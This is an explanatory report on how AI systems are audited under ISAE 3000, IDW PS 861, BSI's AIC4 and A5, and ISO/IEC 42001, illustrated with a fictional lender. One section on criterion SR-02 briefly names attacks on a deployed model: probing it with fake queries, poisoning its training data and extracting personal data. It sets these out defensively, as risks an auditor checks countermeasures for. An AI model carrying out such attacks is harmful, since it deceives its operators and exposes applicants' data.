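# Audit standards for AI systems in development, deployment and use

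## What is an audit of an AI system, and what does an audit standard do?

In an audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, an independent auditor gathers evidence about the system, or about the organisation that builds or runs it, compares the evidence with stated criteria and reports the result to others. The auditor may test the system directly, for instance by comparing a lending model's approval rates for men and women. The auditor may also examine the people and routines around the system, for example by checking who approved the training data, who can change the model and who notices when it goes wrong. Audit standards are the published rules for this work. Auditors of company accounts have worked under such rules for decades, and much of the vocabulary of AI audits comes from financial auditing.

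Outside accountancy, people use the word "audit" loosely. It can mean a consultant's review, an academic's test of a public website or a questionnaire that a vendor fills in about its own product. Audits also differ in what they assess, so a company can do well in one and badly in another. A policy paper by the accounting firm EY and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, which Accountancy Today reported on, distinguishes three kinds of assessment. Governance assessments look at oversight structures. Conformity assessments check compliance with laws and standards (a wider sense than the term has in EU product law). Performance assessments measure a system against quality and output targets.

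### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants call the strict form of this work an assurance engagement. The main international text is ISAE 3000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote for engagements on subjects other than historical financial information. National bodies adopt it, including the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, whose edition is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner aims to obtain enough evidence, of good enough quality, to express a conclusion that raises intended users' confidence in information about a subject matter. Those users must include someone other than the party responsible for the subject matter.

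*AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, published in *Compact*, a journal linked to the accounting firm KPMG, illustrates these terms with a fictional lender called SmartLoan. SmartLoan uses a machine-learning model to score loan applicants on their income, recurring expenses, debts and payment behaviour. Depending on the score, an application is automatically approved, automatically rejected or reviewed by staff.

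SmartLoan is the responsible party, because it answers for the model. An outside audit firm is the practitioner. The intended users could be a financial supervisor, the investors who fund the loans, or the applicants. In *What is AI assurance in practice*, published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), Deloitte partner Mark Cankett says those who may need assurance include developers, deployers, dataset suppliers and the people subject to an AI system's outputs. According to ICAEW's *The five elements*, the responsible party must also acknowledge its responsibility, so that the auditor does not end up answering for the system.

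This structure excludes much useful work. Under ISAE 3000, neither consulting nor an agreed-upon procedures engagement counts as assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out tests that the client has specified and lists the findings without drawing a conclusion. For example, a firm that calculates SmartLoan's approval rates as the client specified and reports the figures has given no opinion on whether they are acceptable.

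The underlying subject matter is what is being measured, here how the model treated applicants over a year. The subject matter information is the result of measuring it against the criteria, such as SmartLoan's statement that its model met its fairness limit. In an attestation engagement, SmartLoan does the measuring and the practitioner checks the result. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. The practitioner in an attestation engagement may conclude only that the company's statement is fairly stated, which can be true even if the system is mediocre.

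Criteria are the benchmarks for the measurement. One fairness metric in the Compact article is the statistical parity difference, which is one group's approval rate minus another's. Suppose SmartLoan's model approves 60% of men and 52% of women, a difference of eight percentage points. To judge whether that is a failure, somebody has to set a limit beforehand and decide whether the comparison should account for applicants' incomes. The assurance report must identify the criteria so that readers can understand the basis of the conclusion.

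In the accountants' scheme, evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. For SmartLoan, it could include logs of error rates, records of who has access to the model, and a rerun of old applications to check that they still get the same scores. Sometimes the practitioner cannot get the evidence because records are gone or the client refuses a test. If no other procedure can supply it, the practitioner cannot give a clean conclusion.

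The conclusion must be in writing. A practitioner may also use a symbol, such as a seal on a website, but only if the full report is readily available with it, for example through a link. The conclusion need not be favourable. A qualified conclusion contains an exception ("except for ..."), an adverse conclusion is negative, and in a disclaimer the practitioner declines to conclude. Which one applies depends on how serious the problem is and whether its effects are pervasive, which roughly means that they extend beyond one part of the information or undermine a substantial share of it.

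### Reasonable and limited assurance

Practitioners offer two levels of confidence. One is reasonable assurance, for which the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and then gives a positive opinion. For SmartLoan, the opinion might read: "In our opinion, the credit model complied, in all material respects, with the stated fairness criteria during 2026."

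For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work than for reasonable assurance and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The conclusion is worded negatively: "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the credit model failed to comply, in all material respects, with the stated fairness criteria during 2026." This conclusion depends much more than a reasonable assurance conclusion on how hard the practitioner looked, though the two can look alike to a hurried reader. A limited assurance report therefore ordinarily describes the work at greater length. If the practitioner could not obtain the evidence that the plan called for, and has no substitute, ISAE 3000 does not allow a conclusion, even if no sign of a problem has turned up.

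Neither level of assurance is a guarantee or corresponds to a percentage. The IAASB, writing about audits of accounts, acknowledges that nobody can precisely define "reasonable assurance" or "sufficient appropriate audit evidence". It also acknowledges that an auditor may do good work and still miss a material error, especially where people have forged documents or colluded. Accountants can rely on long practice to decide how much evidence is normal, but auditors of AI systems have much less practice to draw on.

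AI work is starting to use the terms "reasonable assurance" and "limited assurance" somewhat loosely. Compact advises auditors to separate, in their reports, procedures that support reasonable assurance, such as independent tests of the model's predictions, from procedures that support limited assurance, such as reviews of controls and documents. Under ISAE 3000, however, the level of assurance applies to the whole engagement and depends on how far all the evidence together reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion. An auditor whose conclusion is about a company's controls can therefore reach reasonable assurance without testing any predictions.

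### Design and operating effectiveness

A control is a rule, process or technical measure meant to prevent or detect a failure. Auditors assess whether a control would work if people followed it (design effectiveness) and whether it did work throughout a stated period (operating effectiveness).

Suppose SmartLoan requires an analyst to compare approval rates across age groups every month and alert the risk committee if the gap exceeds a set limit. To judge the design of this rule, the auditor reads it, follows one month's check from start to finish, and considers whether it would catch the failure that SmartLoan is worried about. If the analyst looks only at cases that staff reviewed by hand, for example, the check misses every automatic rejection, however carefully the analyst does it. To judge the rule's operation, the auditor picks a sample of months and asks for records of the calculation,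 its date, any alert, and the committee's response. If staff skipped the check from June to September, the rule fails this second test even if its design is sound.

Buyers of cloud services know the distinction from SOC 2 reports, an American format in which an accountant reports on a service provider's controls. A type 1 report covers the design of controls at a single date, and a type 2 report covers their design and operation over a period, often six or twelve months. Both describe the past, and ISAE 3000 suggests that a report on controls may need to warn that past effectiveness is no guide to later periods, since conditions change and compliance can deteriorate. This warning is especially relevant to AI because of drift, a change in a system's performance when its data or circumstances come to differ from those it was built on. SmartLoan's staff could run every control as before while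 a recession made the model's predictions steadily worse.

### Rules for the auditor and requirements for the system

ISAE 3000 is a standard for the auditor's conduct, covering independence, planning, evidence and reporting. It applies equally to greenhouse gas figures and loan models, so it does not specify how accurate a model should be or how large a gap in approval rates is tolerable. Those requirements have to come from a catalogue of criteria. According to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, auditors can evaluate an AI system against the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Some documents combine audit method and requirements, such as IDW PS 861, the German accountants' standard for audits of AI systems.

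An audit needs both the catalogue and the rules for the auditor. Without the catalogue, two firms could each follow ISAE 3000 faithfully, choose different fairness limits for the same model, and publish opposite conclusions that are both correct. If there were no rules for the auditor, SmartLoan could work through the catalogue itself, tick every line and publish the result, with no independent person having seen any evidence.

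Several people in the field think that finding a method for AI audits is easier than finding criteria to audit against. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a blog post by an AI audit firm, argues that ISAE 3000 supplies the structure and that auditors lack the content to put in it. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a report in which two accountancy bodies list a lack of suitable criteria among the more prominent obstacles. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of tech policy, also thinks existing standards such as ISAE 3000 can work for AI, though she accepts that there is a debate to be had, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*. All of them have some interest in this answer, since accountants and audit firms would do the work. Their diagnosis still looks right,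 because the definition of an assurance engagement isn't specific to finance, but someone has to set criteria such as a fairness limit for loan models.

Compact argues that auditors should start now, using professional judgment and choosing criteria to suit the system and its risks. The article acknowledges that this leads to inconsistency between audits, and recommends that organisations adopt recognised frameworks and disclose how they chose their criteria. These steps help only in part, because the NIST framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Two lenders can both adopt it and still set different limits. Researchers are trying to supply more of the missing content. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype framework for outside auditors and reports early evidence that it works across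 different kinds of organisation and finds problems specific to the system being audited.

### Who writes the standards

Five kinds of body write rules or criteria for AI audits. Except for the public audit offices, they mostly leave the auditing to others.

| Who writes | Examples | What the auditor examines | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountancy bodies | ISAE 3000 (IAASB), IDW PS 861 (Germany) | A system, a set of controls, or a company's statement about them | An assurance report with a written conclusion |
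| ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations | ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system for AI | A certificate from a certification body |
| Public audit offices | AI accountability framework of the US Government Accountability Office | Public bodies and the AI they use | A report with findings and recommendations, usually public |
| Internal and IT audit bodies | Standards and guides of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) and ISACA | Mostly the auditor's own employer: its governance, risks and IT controls | A report to management and the board, seldom public |
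| Government agencies | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Whatever the auditor who adopts the criteria has agreed to examine | Criteria or guidance, with no opinion attached |

Some standards regulate the auditors. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* describes ISO/IEC 42006, which sets skills, independence and confidentiality requirements for the bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. Accountants have their own code of ethics and quality control rules. Competent practitioners from other professions can use ISAE 3000 only if they work under rules at least as demanding as these.

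Many people who audit AI have no such professional body yet. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) undertook to convene a consortium that would work towards an AI assurance profession, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics. The accountants' rules are also under revision. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* reports that changes to the attestation standards, the American counterparts of ISAE 3000, were proposed in February and March 2026, with comments due by June 30.

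### The lifecycle of a system

Auditors usually divide an AI system's life into stages, because the evidence and the possible failures change from one to the next. A simple division has five:

- **Planning.** The organisation decides what the system is for, who might come to harm and which requirements apply.
- **Development.** Engineers collect data, train the model and test it.
- **Deployment.** Somebody approves the system for release and connects it to real decisions.
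- **Use.** The system runs, and staff monitor it, correct it and sometimes retrain it.
- **Retirement.** The organisation switches the system off and settles what happens to its data, its records and the work it did.

Standards divide an AI system's life cycle in different ways. Compact has six phases: requirements, design, build, test and deploy, monitor, and decommission. It puts testing in the same phase as release, while other schemes count testing as part of development. These labels matter mainly when a system crosses a boundary between phases more than once. If SmartLoan retrains its model every quarter on new loans, one auditor may treat the retraining as ordinary use and look only at the monitoring logs, while another may treat it as new development and ask for the full set of tests again.

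The timing of an audit also limits what the auditor can see. ISAE 3000 covers cases where a process the practitioner needed to observe took place before the engagement began. This applies to much of AI development. An auditor who starts work in the second year of SmartLoan's model being used cannot watch staff choose and clean the training data, and has to rely on records they made at the time or on tests of the finished model.

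### Auditing AI and using AI to audit

*AI-driven audit dynamics*, a training course from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and CIMA, sorts the profession's dealings with AI into auditors' use of AI, clients' use of AI, and assurance over AI. Only the last is an audit of an AI system. Two publications from autumn 2026 are easy to mistake for assurance over AI.

In October the AICPA issued a practice aid, *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*. Its first section covers companies that use AI in financial reporting (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). Auditors should find out early how far a company relies on AI, directly in its accounts or indirectly through other business functions, and should consider data quality, hallucinations (false outputs presented as fact), explainability and bias. The second section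 covers the audit firm's own tools. The partner in charge of an audit should understand the tools, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure that staff use them properly (Bacudo, 2026; Umesh, 2026, *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*). The auditor remains responsible for the opinion regardless of the software used.

All of this serves the audit of the accounts. An auditor of SmartLoan's financial statements would care about the credit model if its risk scores fed into the company's estimate of its loan losses. If the model rejected older applicants unfairly but the loan book was correctly valued, the auditor could still give a clean opinion on the accounts.

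The IAASB's publication is narrower still. On November 11, 2026, the board released the first part of its *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*, on the AI tools that firms use in audits and other assurance engagements. The first guide explains what such a tool is, describes its life cycle and sets out who in a firm is responsible for its quality. The board plans further guides in 2027 on checking tools before deployment, using them in particular engagements and monitoring them afterwards. The guides are non-authoritative and add no requirements to the existing standards.

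Neither publication contains criteria for AI systems in general. The AICPA has come somewhat closer in separate guidance, which Bacudo mentions, on how a service provider's use of AI may affect SOC 1 and SOC 2 engagements. In those engagements, the accountant examines controls at the company that runs the AI. But the AICPA wrote the usual SOC 2 criteria (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy) for service providers of every kind.

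## How does a public accountant audit an AI system?

Germany's professional institute for public auditors, the Institut der Wirtschaftsprüfer (IDW), has a standard for auditing AI systems, IDW PS 861, which applies the general assurance rules of ISAE 3000. The IDW published a draft in February 2022, and the final text dates from March 2023. Loitz's *Publikationshinweis* introduced the draft to subscribers of the accounting firm PwC. An audit under PS 861 is separate from the yearly audit of a company's accounts. A company may commission one because business customers or a supervisory authority want outside confirmation of what the company says about its AI system.

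The standard's March 2023 text predates the EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, so an audit covers the Act's requirements only under the general criterion on legal requirements. The IDW has since announced two practice notes on AI in the audit of accounts, which deal with auditors' own use of generative AI and the effects of clients' AI systems on the accounts (Mittelstand Cafe, *Vertrauen in KI setzt unabhängige Prüfung voraus*, 2026).

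### Criteria and parts of the system

PS 861 has four groups of criteria: ethical and legal requirements, traceability, IT security, and performance. For SmartLoan, the fictional lender, the ethical and legal requirements would include the ban on discrimination and any promises the company has made, such as not using applicants' postcodes. Traceability would mean that an outsider with the right skills could take a rejected application and find out which version of the model scored it, what data it used, and which factors counted most. IT security covers who can access the model and its data, and whether someone could alter them unnoticed. Performance is how well the model does the job SmartLoan gave it.

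The auditor applies these criteria to five parts of the system. The examples in the table are for SmartLoan.

| Part of the system | What it includes at SmartLoan | What an auditor might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, compliance and monitoring | The risk committee, the rules for using the model, the monthly checks | Minutes, named responsibilities, records of alerts and responses |
| Data | Past loans, repayment records, applicants' details | Origin of each data set, quality checks, reasons for excluding records |
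| Algorithms and models | The trained scoring model and its earlier versions | Test results, version history, approvals for release |
| Application | The software that turns a score into an approval, a rejection or a staff review | Cut-off scores, logs of decisions, records of staff overrides |
| IT infrastructure | Servers, networks and user accounts | Access lists, backups, records of changes |

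An auditor who looked only at the model could miss errors in how the application uses it. Suppose SmartLoan's data scientists recalibrate the model so that a score of 600 now means what 640 used to mean, but nobody changes the cut-off in the application. The model passes every accuracy test, but the software rejects thousands of applicants whom the company meant to accept. An auditor would find the error by comparing the release notes with the application's settings.

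Performance and security have familiar measurements, but ethical requirements are harder to audit because the company has to turn them into something an auditor can check. According to *AI in Business*, a guide from the German audit and advisory firm Rödl & Partner, companies derive an AI system's objectives from their own strategic goals, while taking ethical values and the law into account. So the company has a large say in the standard it will have to meet above the legal minimum.

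### Accepting the work

ISAE 3000 sets conditions that the auditor must check before accepting an engagement. Someone must be responsible for the system. The subject must be identifiable and measurable, the criteria must be suitable and available to readers, and the auditor must expect to get the evidence. The engagement must also have a rational purpose. If a condition isn't met and the client can't fix that, the auditor must decline unless the law requires them to accept.

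The condition about evidence can easily be a problem with AI systems. If SmartLoan had bought its model from a vendor that would not disclose the training data, the auditor would have little evidence about that part of the system. SmartLoan and the auditor could agree to exclude the training data from the audit. But if the investors who will read the report are worried mainly about the training data, the audit may no longer have a rational purpose.

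The auditor must also be independent, and preparatory work can threaten that. *Explainable AI*, the German chatbot company Cognigy's account of its own audit under a government catalogue, says that the company and its auditing partner usually assess the service's readiness together before the audit. This lets the company find gaps early, but the audit firm may later judge controls that follow its own suggestions, which the accountants' code of ethics treats as a self-review threat. The firm can point out a missing control and remain independent, but it generally can't give an independent opinion if it has designed the control for the client or decided which risks the client should accept.

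Some services that refer to PS 861 may not be assurance engagements. PKF Fasselt, a German audit firm, offers to help clients with quality assurance of their AI systems on the basis of the standard. Depending on the contract, the client could receive an assurance report or private advice. A customer who hears that a supplier has worked "based on PS 861" therefore has good reason to ask for the report.

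The auditor and client then put the terms in writing, including the criteria, the period and the level of assurance. ISAE 3000 allows them to change the terms only with a reasonable justification, so the client cannot switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because the evidence is turning out badly. Even when a change is justified, the auditor may not disregard evidence obtained before it.

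### The description and the statement

The company's management writes a description of the AI system and a statement about that description. The description covers the system's purpose, its boundaries, its parts and the controls over them. SmartLoan's statement might read, "The description presents our credit scoring system fairly, and the controls in it were suitably designed and operated effectively from January 1 to December 31, 2026." If the engagement covers only the design of the controls, the statement addresses their design on a given date and leaves out whether they operated effectively.

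The auditor begins by checking the description against the real system. One method is a walk-through, in which the auditor follows a single loan application from the web form to the decision and notes every step that the description leaves out. Another is to compare the model versions in the description with those on the company's servers. If staff in one branch adjust scores by hand in a spreadsheet that the description does not mention, the description is wrong even if the spreadsheet does no harm.

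Management also has to propose criteria precise enough for two auditors to reach much the same result. ISAE 3000 has five tests for suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. "The model treats applicants fairly" fails on reliability, because reasonable people would measure fairness differently. A better criterion would be that, in each quarter, the approval rates of men and women in the same income band differ by no more than five percentage points. It can still fail on completeness if it ignores age, or on neutrality if the company chose its income bands after seeing which ones gave the best result.

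Under ISAE 3000, the auditor may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law, or from a recognised body that consulted openly on them, unless something suggests otherwise. If the company wrote the criteria itself, the auditor must apply the five tests. If the auditor finds out only after starting work that the criteria are unsuitable, they must either withdraw from the engagement or modify the conclusion.

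### Materiality and risk

An error is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the decisions of the report's users. In an audit of accounts, the auditor often starts from a percentage of profit or revenue to judge this, but AI systems have no such common unit. An auditor of SmartLoan has to ask how large an error in the approval rates must be to matter to investors or a supervisor, and whether some errors matter at any size. For example, a single hidden rule that rejects everyone above a certain age would matter, even though a two-point error in an accuracy figure may not.

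The auditor then looks for places where management's statement is most likely to be wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must assess these risks; for limited assurance, the auditor identifies the areas where a material error is likely to arise. SmartLoan's repayment data are an obvious place to look. The company learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it cannot know how many rejected applicants would have repaid. If its description claims that the model "correctly identifies bad risks", the records can at best partly support that claim. The auditor may ask management to narrow the wording or provide other evidence, such as results from an experiment in which the company approved some borderline applicants at random.

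Frequent retraining, purchased data and staff who can override the model would also raise the assessed risk. The auditor plans more work in these areas and less where a mistake would be small or easy to notice.

### Testing controls and testing the system

Much of the evidence comes from tests of controls. Suppose SmartLoan's staff override the model thousands of times a year and must record a reason each time. The auditor draws a random sample of overrides and checks whether each has a recorded reason. If staff skip the record in 5% of cases, the chance that a sample of 25 contains no failures is 0.95 to the power of 25, or about 28%, so a clean sample of that size is weak evidence that the true failure rate is zero rather than 5%. With 60 cases, the chance falls below 5%.

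An automated control takes fewer tests than a manual one. If software blocks the release of any model that fails the fairness check, the auditor can submit a model that should fail and see whether the software blocks it. One such test supplies much of the evidence the auditor needs, as long as nobody changed the software during the year or had a way around it. So few tests are not enough for a trained model. A sensible score on one application is little evidence that the model will score the next one sensibly, because nobody wrote down the rule it applies to both.

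The auditor therefore has to test many cases to check claims about performance. Suppose SmartLoan uses a second AI tool to read applicants' income from payslips, and its description claims that the tool is right at least 97% of the time. The auditor has people read 200 payslips and finds that the tool made nine errors, an accuracy of 95.5%. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because a tool that was 97% accurate would make nine or more errors in 200 about 15% of the time. If the auditor checked 2,000 payslips and found 90 errors, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The smaller test costs a tenth as much, but the client could plausibly attribute its result to chance.

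### Experts and the final report

Few accountants can judge a machine-learning model on their own, and ISAE 3000 lets them use experts. The auditor has to assess the expert's competence and objectivity, understand the field well enough to agree on the scope of the work, and evaluate whether the result is adequate for the audit. The same requirements apply to work by SmartLoan's own data scientists, with more caution about objectivity. The auditor keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion, and so has good reason to question the expert closely. To do that and to evaluate the expert's work, the audit team needs someone who knows what to ask and can tell, for example, a sensible test set from one that makes the model look better than it is.

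Near the end, management confirms in writing that it has given the auditor all the relevant information it knows of. If management refuses, the auditor must disclaim a conclusion or withdraw. The auditor also considers events up to the date of the report. If SmartLoan replaces the model in January, after the period has ended but before the auditor signs, readers may need to know that the report covers a system no longer in use.

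The report identifies the system, the period and the criteria, and states what management and the auditor are each responsible for. It then summarises the auditor's work, describes any significant inherent limitations and gives the conclusion. If SmartLoan skipped its monthly fairness check from June to September but its other controls worked, the auditor could give a qualified conclusion, with an exception for that check.

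### What follows from auditing management's own description

Management decides which parts of the AI system the audit covers. SmartLoan could describe its scoring model and leave out the advertising software that decides who sees the loan offer. If the description discloses this omission, the auditor can give a clean conclusion even though the advertising software shows the offer mainly to young men. ISAE 3000 offers some protection because an omission counts as a misstatement if it would mislead readers. But an openly stated boundary is harder to object to, and readers have to notice what lies outside it.

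Management also decides how much to promise, so someone who compares only the audit conclusions could choose the less accurate system. For example, a company that claims 99% accuracy and reaches 97% may get a qualified conclusion, while a competitor that claims 80% and reaches 82% gets a clean one.

Under ISAE 3000, a company that admits a serious fault can still receive an unqualified conclusion. If SmartLoan correctly states that its model broke the fairness limit in the third quarter, the auditor would normally give a qualified or adverse conclusion about the system itself. But if the terms of the engagement specifically require a conclusion on SmartLoan's statement, the auditor gives an unqualified conclusion, because the statement is true. The auditor must also add a paragraph that draws attention to the admission, but a reader who skips from the title to the opinion could still think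 the model met the limit.

This approach still has advantages. The company knows its system better than any outsider, and it has to make written claims that someone can prove false. Its description also gives readers detail that a verdict alone would not. In a direct engagement, where the auditor measures the system against the criteria, the company could not choose a flattering way to present its results. But the auditor would still depend on the company for data and access, and would probably need more time. Auditing the description works best for readers who can study the whole report and ask for changes, such as a bank about to buy SmartLoan's model, rather than for loan applicants, who are unlikely to see it.

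### The government's catalogue for AI in the cloud

An external catalogue of criteria limits management's freedom. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published one, the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)*, on February 2, 2021. It sets a baseline of security for AI services that rely on standard machine-learning methods and improve through training data. Its use is voluntary. It is written for cloud customers, who run part of their business on someone else's system and usually cannot inspect the safeguards.

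AIC4 covers seven areas: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias. It extends an older BSI catalogue, the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5), which contains security requirements for any cloud service. According to BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, AIC4 adds only what is specific to AI, so a customer usually needs both reports.

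KPMG, which helps cloud providers prepare for AIC4, tells them that an AIC4 audit requires a valid C5 attestation, and offers help in obtaining "AIC4 certification". According to the BSI, however, AIC4 could in principle be combined with a comparable catalogue other than C5, and no certification procedure for AIC4 exists. Providers receive an auditor's report instead. The BSI is the better authority on both points because it wrote AIC4.

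The word "certification" also suggests official approval, which the BSI does not give. The BSI does not select the auditors, take part in the audits, or receive or review the reports. It tells customers to request the C5 and AIC4 reports regularly, for example once a year, and to analyse them closely. The existence of a report does not show that a service is robust or accurate enough for a particular purpose. Customers have to judge that themselves, and they bear the remaining risk.

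Companies use the AIC4 catalogue. Cognigy describes its platform as one of the first in the world to complete an AIC4 audit. Deutsche Telekom had PwC audit its own chatbot service, which runs on that platform, against the same criteria. The two audits can overlap, but one can't replace the other, because Telekom decides what its chatbot does, which data it can reach and who may change it. A buyer of Telekom's service needs to see how Telekom's audit report deals with the Cognigy platform. Cognigy writes that firms such as PwC can now "officially confirm" the security and trustworthiness of AI applications, which is a considerably stronger claim than the BSI itself makes.

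AIC4 covers information security, so several of its areas are narrower than their names suggest. It addresses bias only where bias affects security, because the BSI has no mandate to rule on moral questions. SmartLoan could therefore meet the bias criteria even if its approval rates were unfair in ways that do not affect security. The catalogue also does not cover whether a service handles personal data lawfully.

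The criteria on explainability leave providers much of the freedom that the catalogue was supposed to limit. EX-01 and EX-02 require the provider to analyse whether its service needs to be explainable and, if so, to take suitable measures. One provider could decide that customers need a reason for every score, and another that a general description of the model is enough. Because what these criteria require depends so strongly on the provider's own decisions, the BSI wants the audit report to document the need for explainability, the measures taken and their limits. The BSI also considers it an open question how far anyone can audit explainability or robustness (the ability of a system to keep working under unusual or hostile inputs), especially in neural networks.

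The catalogue is also dated in the AI methods it focuses on. It was written with methods such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), boosting and deep neural networks in mind, with image classification and language processing as typical uses. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, was not an explicit focus, although it is now commonly used to train chatbots and AI agents. The BSI intended to address it in a revision but has since decided not to update the current version, because international work on test criteria and methods is still moving quickly. Auditors can adapt parts of AIC4 to newer systems, but they may each do so differently.

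### From one criterion to the evidence

The AIC4 criterion SR-02, one of the BSI's examples, shows how an auditor derives a list of documents and tests from a short requirement. SR-02 builds on the systematic risk management process covered by C5 criterion OIS-06 and requires the provider to consider AI-specific attacks within that process.

Suppose SmartLoan now sells its scoring model to other lenders as a cloud service. A fraudster could send thousands of fake applications to learn which details raise the score. Someone with access to the training data could add false repayment records so that a certain type of applicant passes. An attacker might also extract personal data from the model, a threat the BSI explicitly mentions. Ordinary cloud security does not prevent all of these attacks, because the fraudster may be using a valid customer account.

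To meet SR-02, SmartLoan sets up a control in which its security staff and data scientists review a list of possible attacks every quarter and before each release of a retrained model. They rate each attack by likelihood and impact, choose a countermeasure and name the person responsible. Cognigy also rated threats by likelihood and impact when it developed its platform. Its published list has seven categories, from deliberate manipulation of training data to fires and floods.

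To assess the design of SmartLoan's control, the auditor would ask for the written procedure, the list of attacks and an explanation of where the list came from. A list copied from a general IT handbook might omit manipulated training data, and the control would then have a design fault even if staff followed it faithfully. The auditor would also trace one attack from start to finish. For the attack using the invented applications, the countermeasure might be a limit of 500 queries an hour for each customer, with an alert to the security team when a customer reaches it.

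For its operation over a year, the auditor could ask for:

- the four quarterly risk registers, with dates and the names of those who took part;
- the release log of the model, to compare with the dates of the reviews;
- the work orders for countermeasures, with evidence that someone completed them;
- the system settings that contain the query limit, and a list of people who can change them;
- the alerts from the year and a record of what the security team did about them.

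The auditor would test the system as well as review documents. To check a documented limit of 500 queries per hour, an expert on the team could send 501 within an hour from a test account. If the system answers all of them, it is not enforcing the limit.

Now suppose the release log shows that a model was retrained on May 12 with new data from an outside supplier, and the next review of attacks took place on July 3. For more than seven weeks, the service used a model trained on data that nobody had assessed for manipulation. The auditor would record a deviation, look for other releases with the same problem, and ask whether another control reduced the risk, such as a check of the supplier's data on arrival. If that control worked well, a single lapse might not change the auditor's conclusion, though it should still appear in the test results. If SmartLoan skipped the review before most releases,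 the auditor could hardly conclude that the control had operated effectively.

Even a perfect result would show only that SmartLoan considered AI-specific attacks in its risk management, acted on its own ratings, and had one countermeasure that worked in the query test. Testing whether the model would withstand a skilled attacker requires attacking the model itself.

### The A5 draft

The BSI has drafted a broader framework, the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5). It published a community draft in German and took comments until August 31, 2026, according to *A5* (2026), a summary by the German security consultancy usd. A5 is meant for developers, providers and operators of AI systems and the people who oversee them, while AIC4 is limited to cloud services.

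The audit method follows the C5 approach and is based on ISAE 3000, so users of the earlier catalogues will recognise it. An audit firm that already reports on cloud services could keep much of its procedure and change the criteria. The scope has widened from information security to the trustworthiness of AI systems, and usd expects the draft to interest organisations preparing for the EU AI Act.

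The first criteria in the draft form a baseline module that does not depend on any particular technology or application. This should keep it from becoming outdated as AIC4 did, which focused on particular machine-learning methods. But a module for every kind of AI can hardly contain the limits that matter most in one field, such as the acceptable difference in approval rates for a loan model or the acceptable rate of missed tumours for a medical one. Unless further modules set those limits, the auditor will still have to get them from the law, another standard or the company's management.

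## What does a certificate for an AI management system show?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a certification body has checked how an organisation directs its work with AI. Unlike an accountant's ISAE 3000 report on an AI system, it contains no opinion on whether any particular system works. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) applies to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI systems. The European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in March 2026, but it does not replace EN 18286, the separate European standard written for the EU AI Act.

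### The management cycle

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure as ISO 9001, the quality management standard, and ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. All three use a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting. A company that already follows either of the other two can add AI to its existing routines.

SmartLoan, the fictional lender, would start by writing down which of its activities the management system covers and its role for each AI system. It has two roles for its scoring model because it both builds and uses the model. Top management adopts an AI policy, which must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. It also makes someone responsible for telling top management how the management system performs. The company then assesses its risks, sets objectives and plans how to reach them.

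Staff carry out the plans and monitor the results. Internal auditors check whether people follow the rules, and top management reviews the whole system at planned intervals. If an internal audit finds that two models went live without the required approval, SmartLoan has to deal with both releases and remove the cause, perhaps by changing its software so that nobody can release an unapproved model.

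ISO/IEC 42001 leaves much of the content of a management system to the organisation. By design, it gives no specific guidance on management processes, and it defines data quality as data meeting the organisation's own requirements for a specific context. As with the NIST framework, two lenders can follow the standard and still set different limits.

### Risk assessment and impact assessment

The organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones and assess its AI risks against them. It must also carry out an AI system impact assessment, a documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing the effects of AI on individuals, groups and societies.

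The two assessments can produce very different results. Suppose SmartLoan's model wrongly rejects 300 nurses because their shift pay makes their income look unstable. The company loses a little interest income, which its risk assessment might rate as minor. For the nurses, a rejection could mean losing a flat or paying far more elsewhere. ISO/IEC 42001 requires SmartLoan to take the results of the impact assessment into account when it assesses risks, but sets no maximum number of wrongful rejections. SmartLoan can therefore record the harm, add a staff review for shift workers, and have management accept the remaining risk.

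### The annex of controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A lists 38 controls, according to *ISO/IEC 42001 (AIMS) Beginner's Guide* (Hamamoto, 2026). They cover policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessments, the system's life cycle, data, information for users and others, the use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. Annex B gives guidance on implementing the controls.

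An organisation selects the controls it needs to treat its risks and doesn't have to adopt every control in Annex A. It compares its selection with the annex to check for omissions, and can add controls of its own. In a statement of applicability, it lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion.

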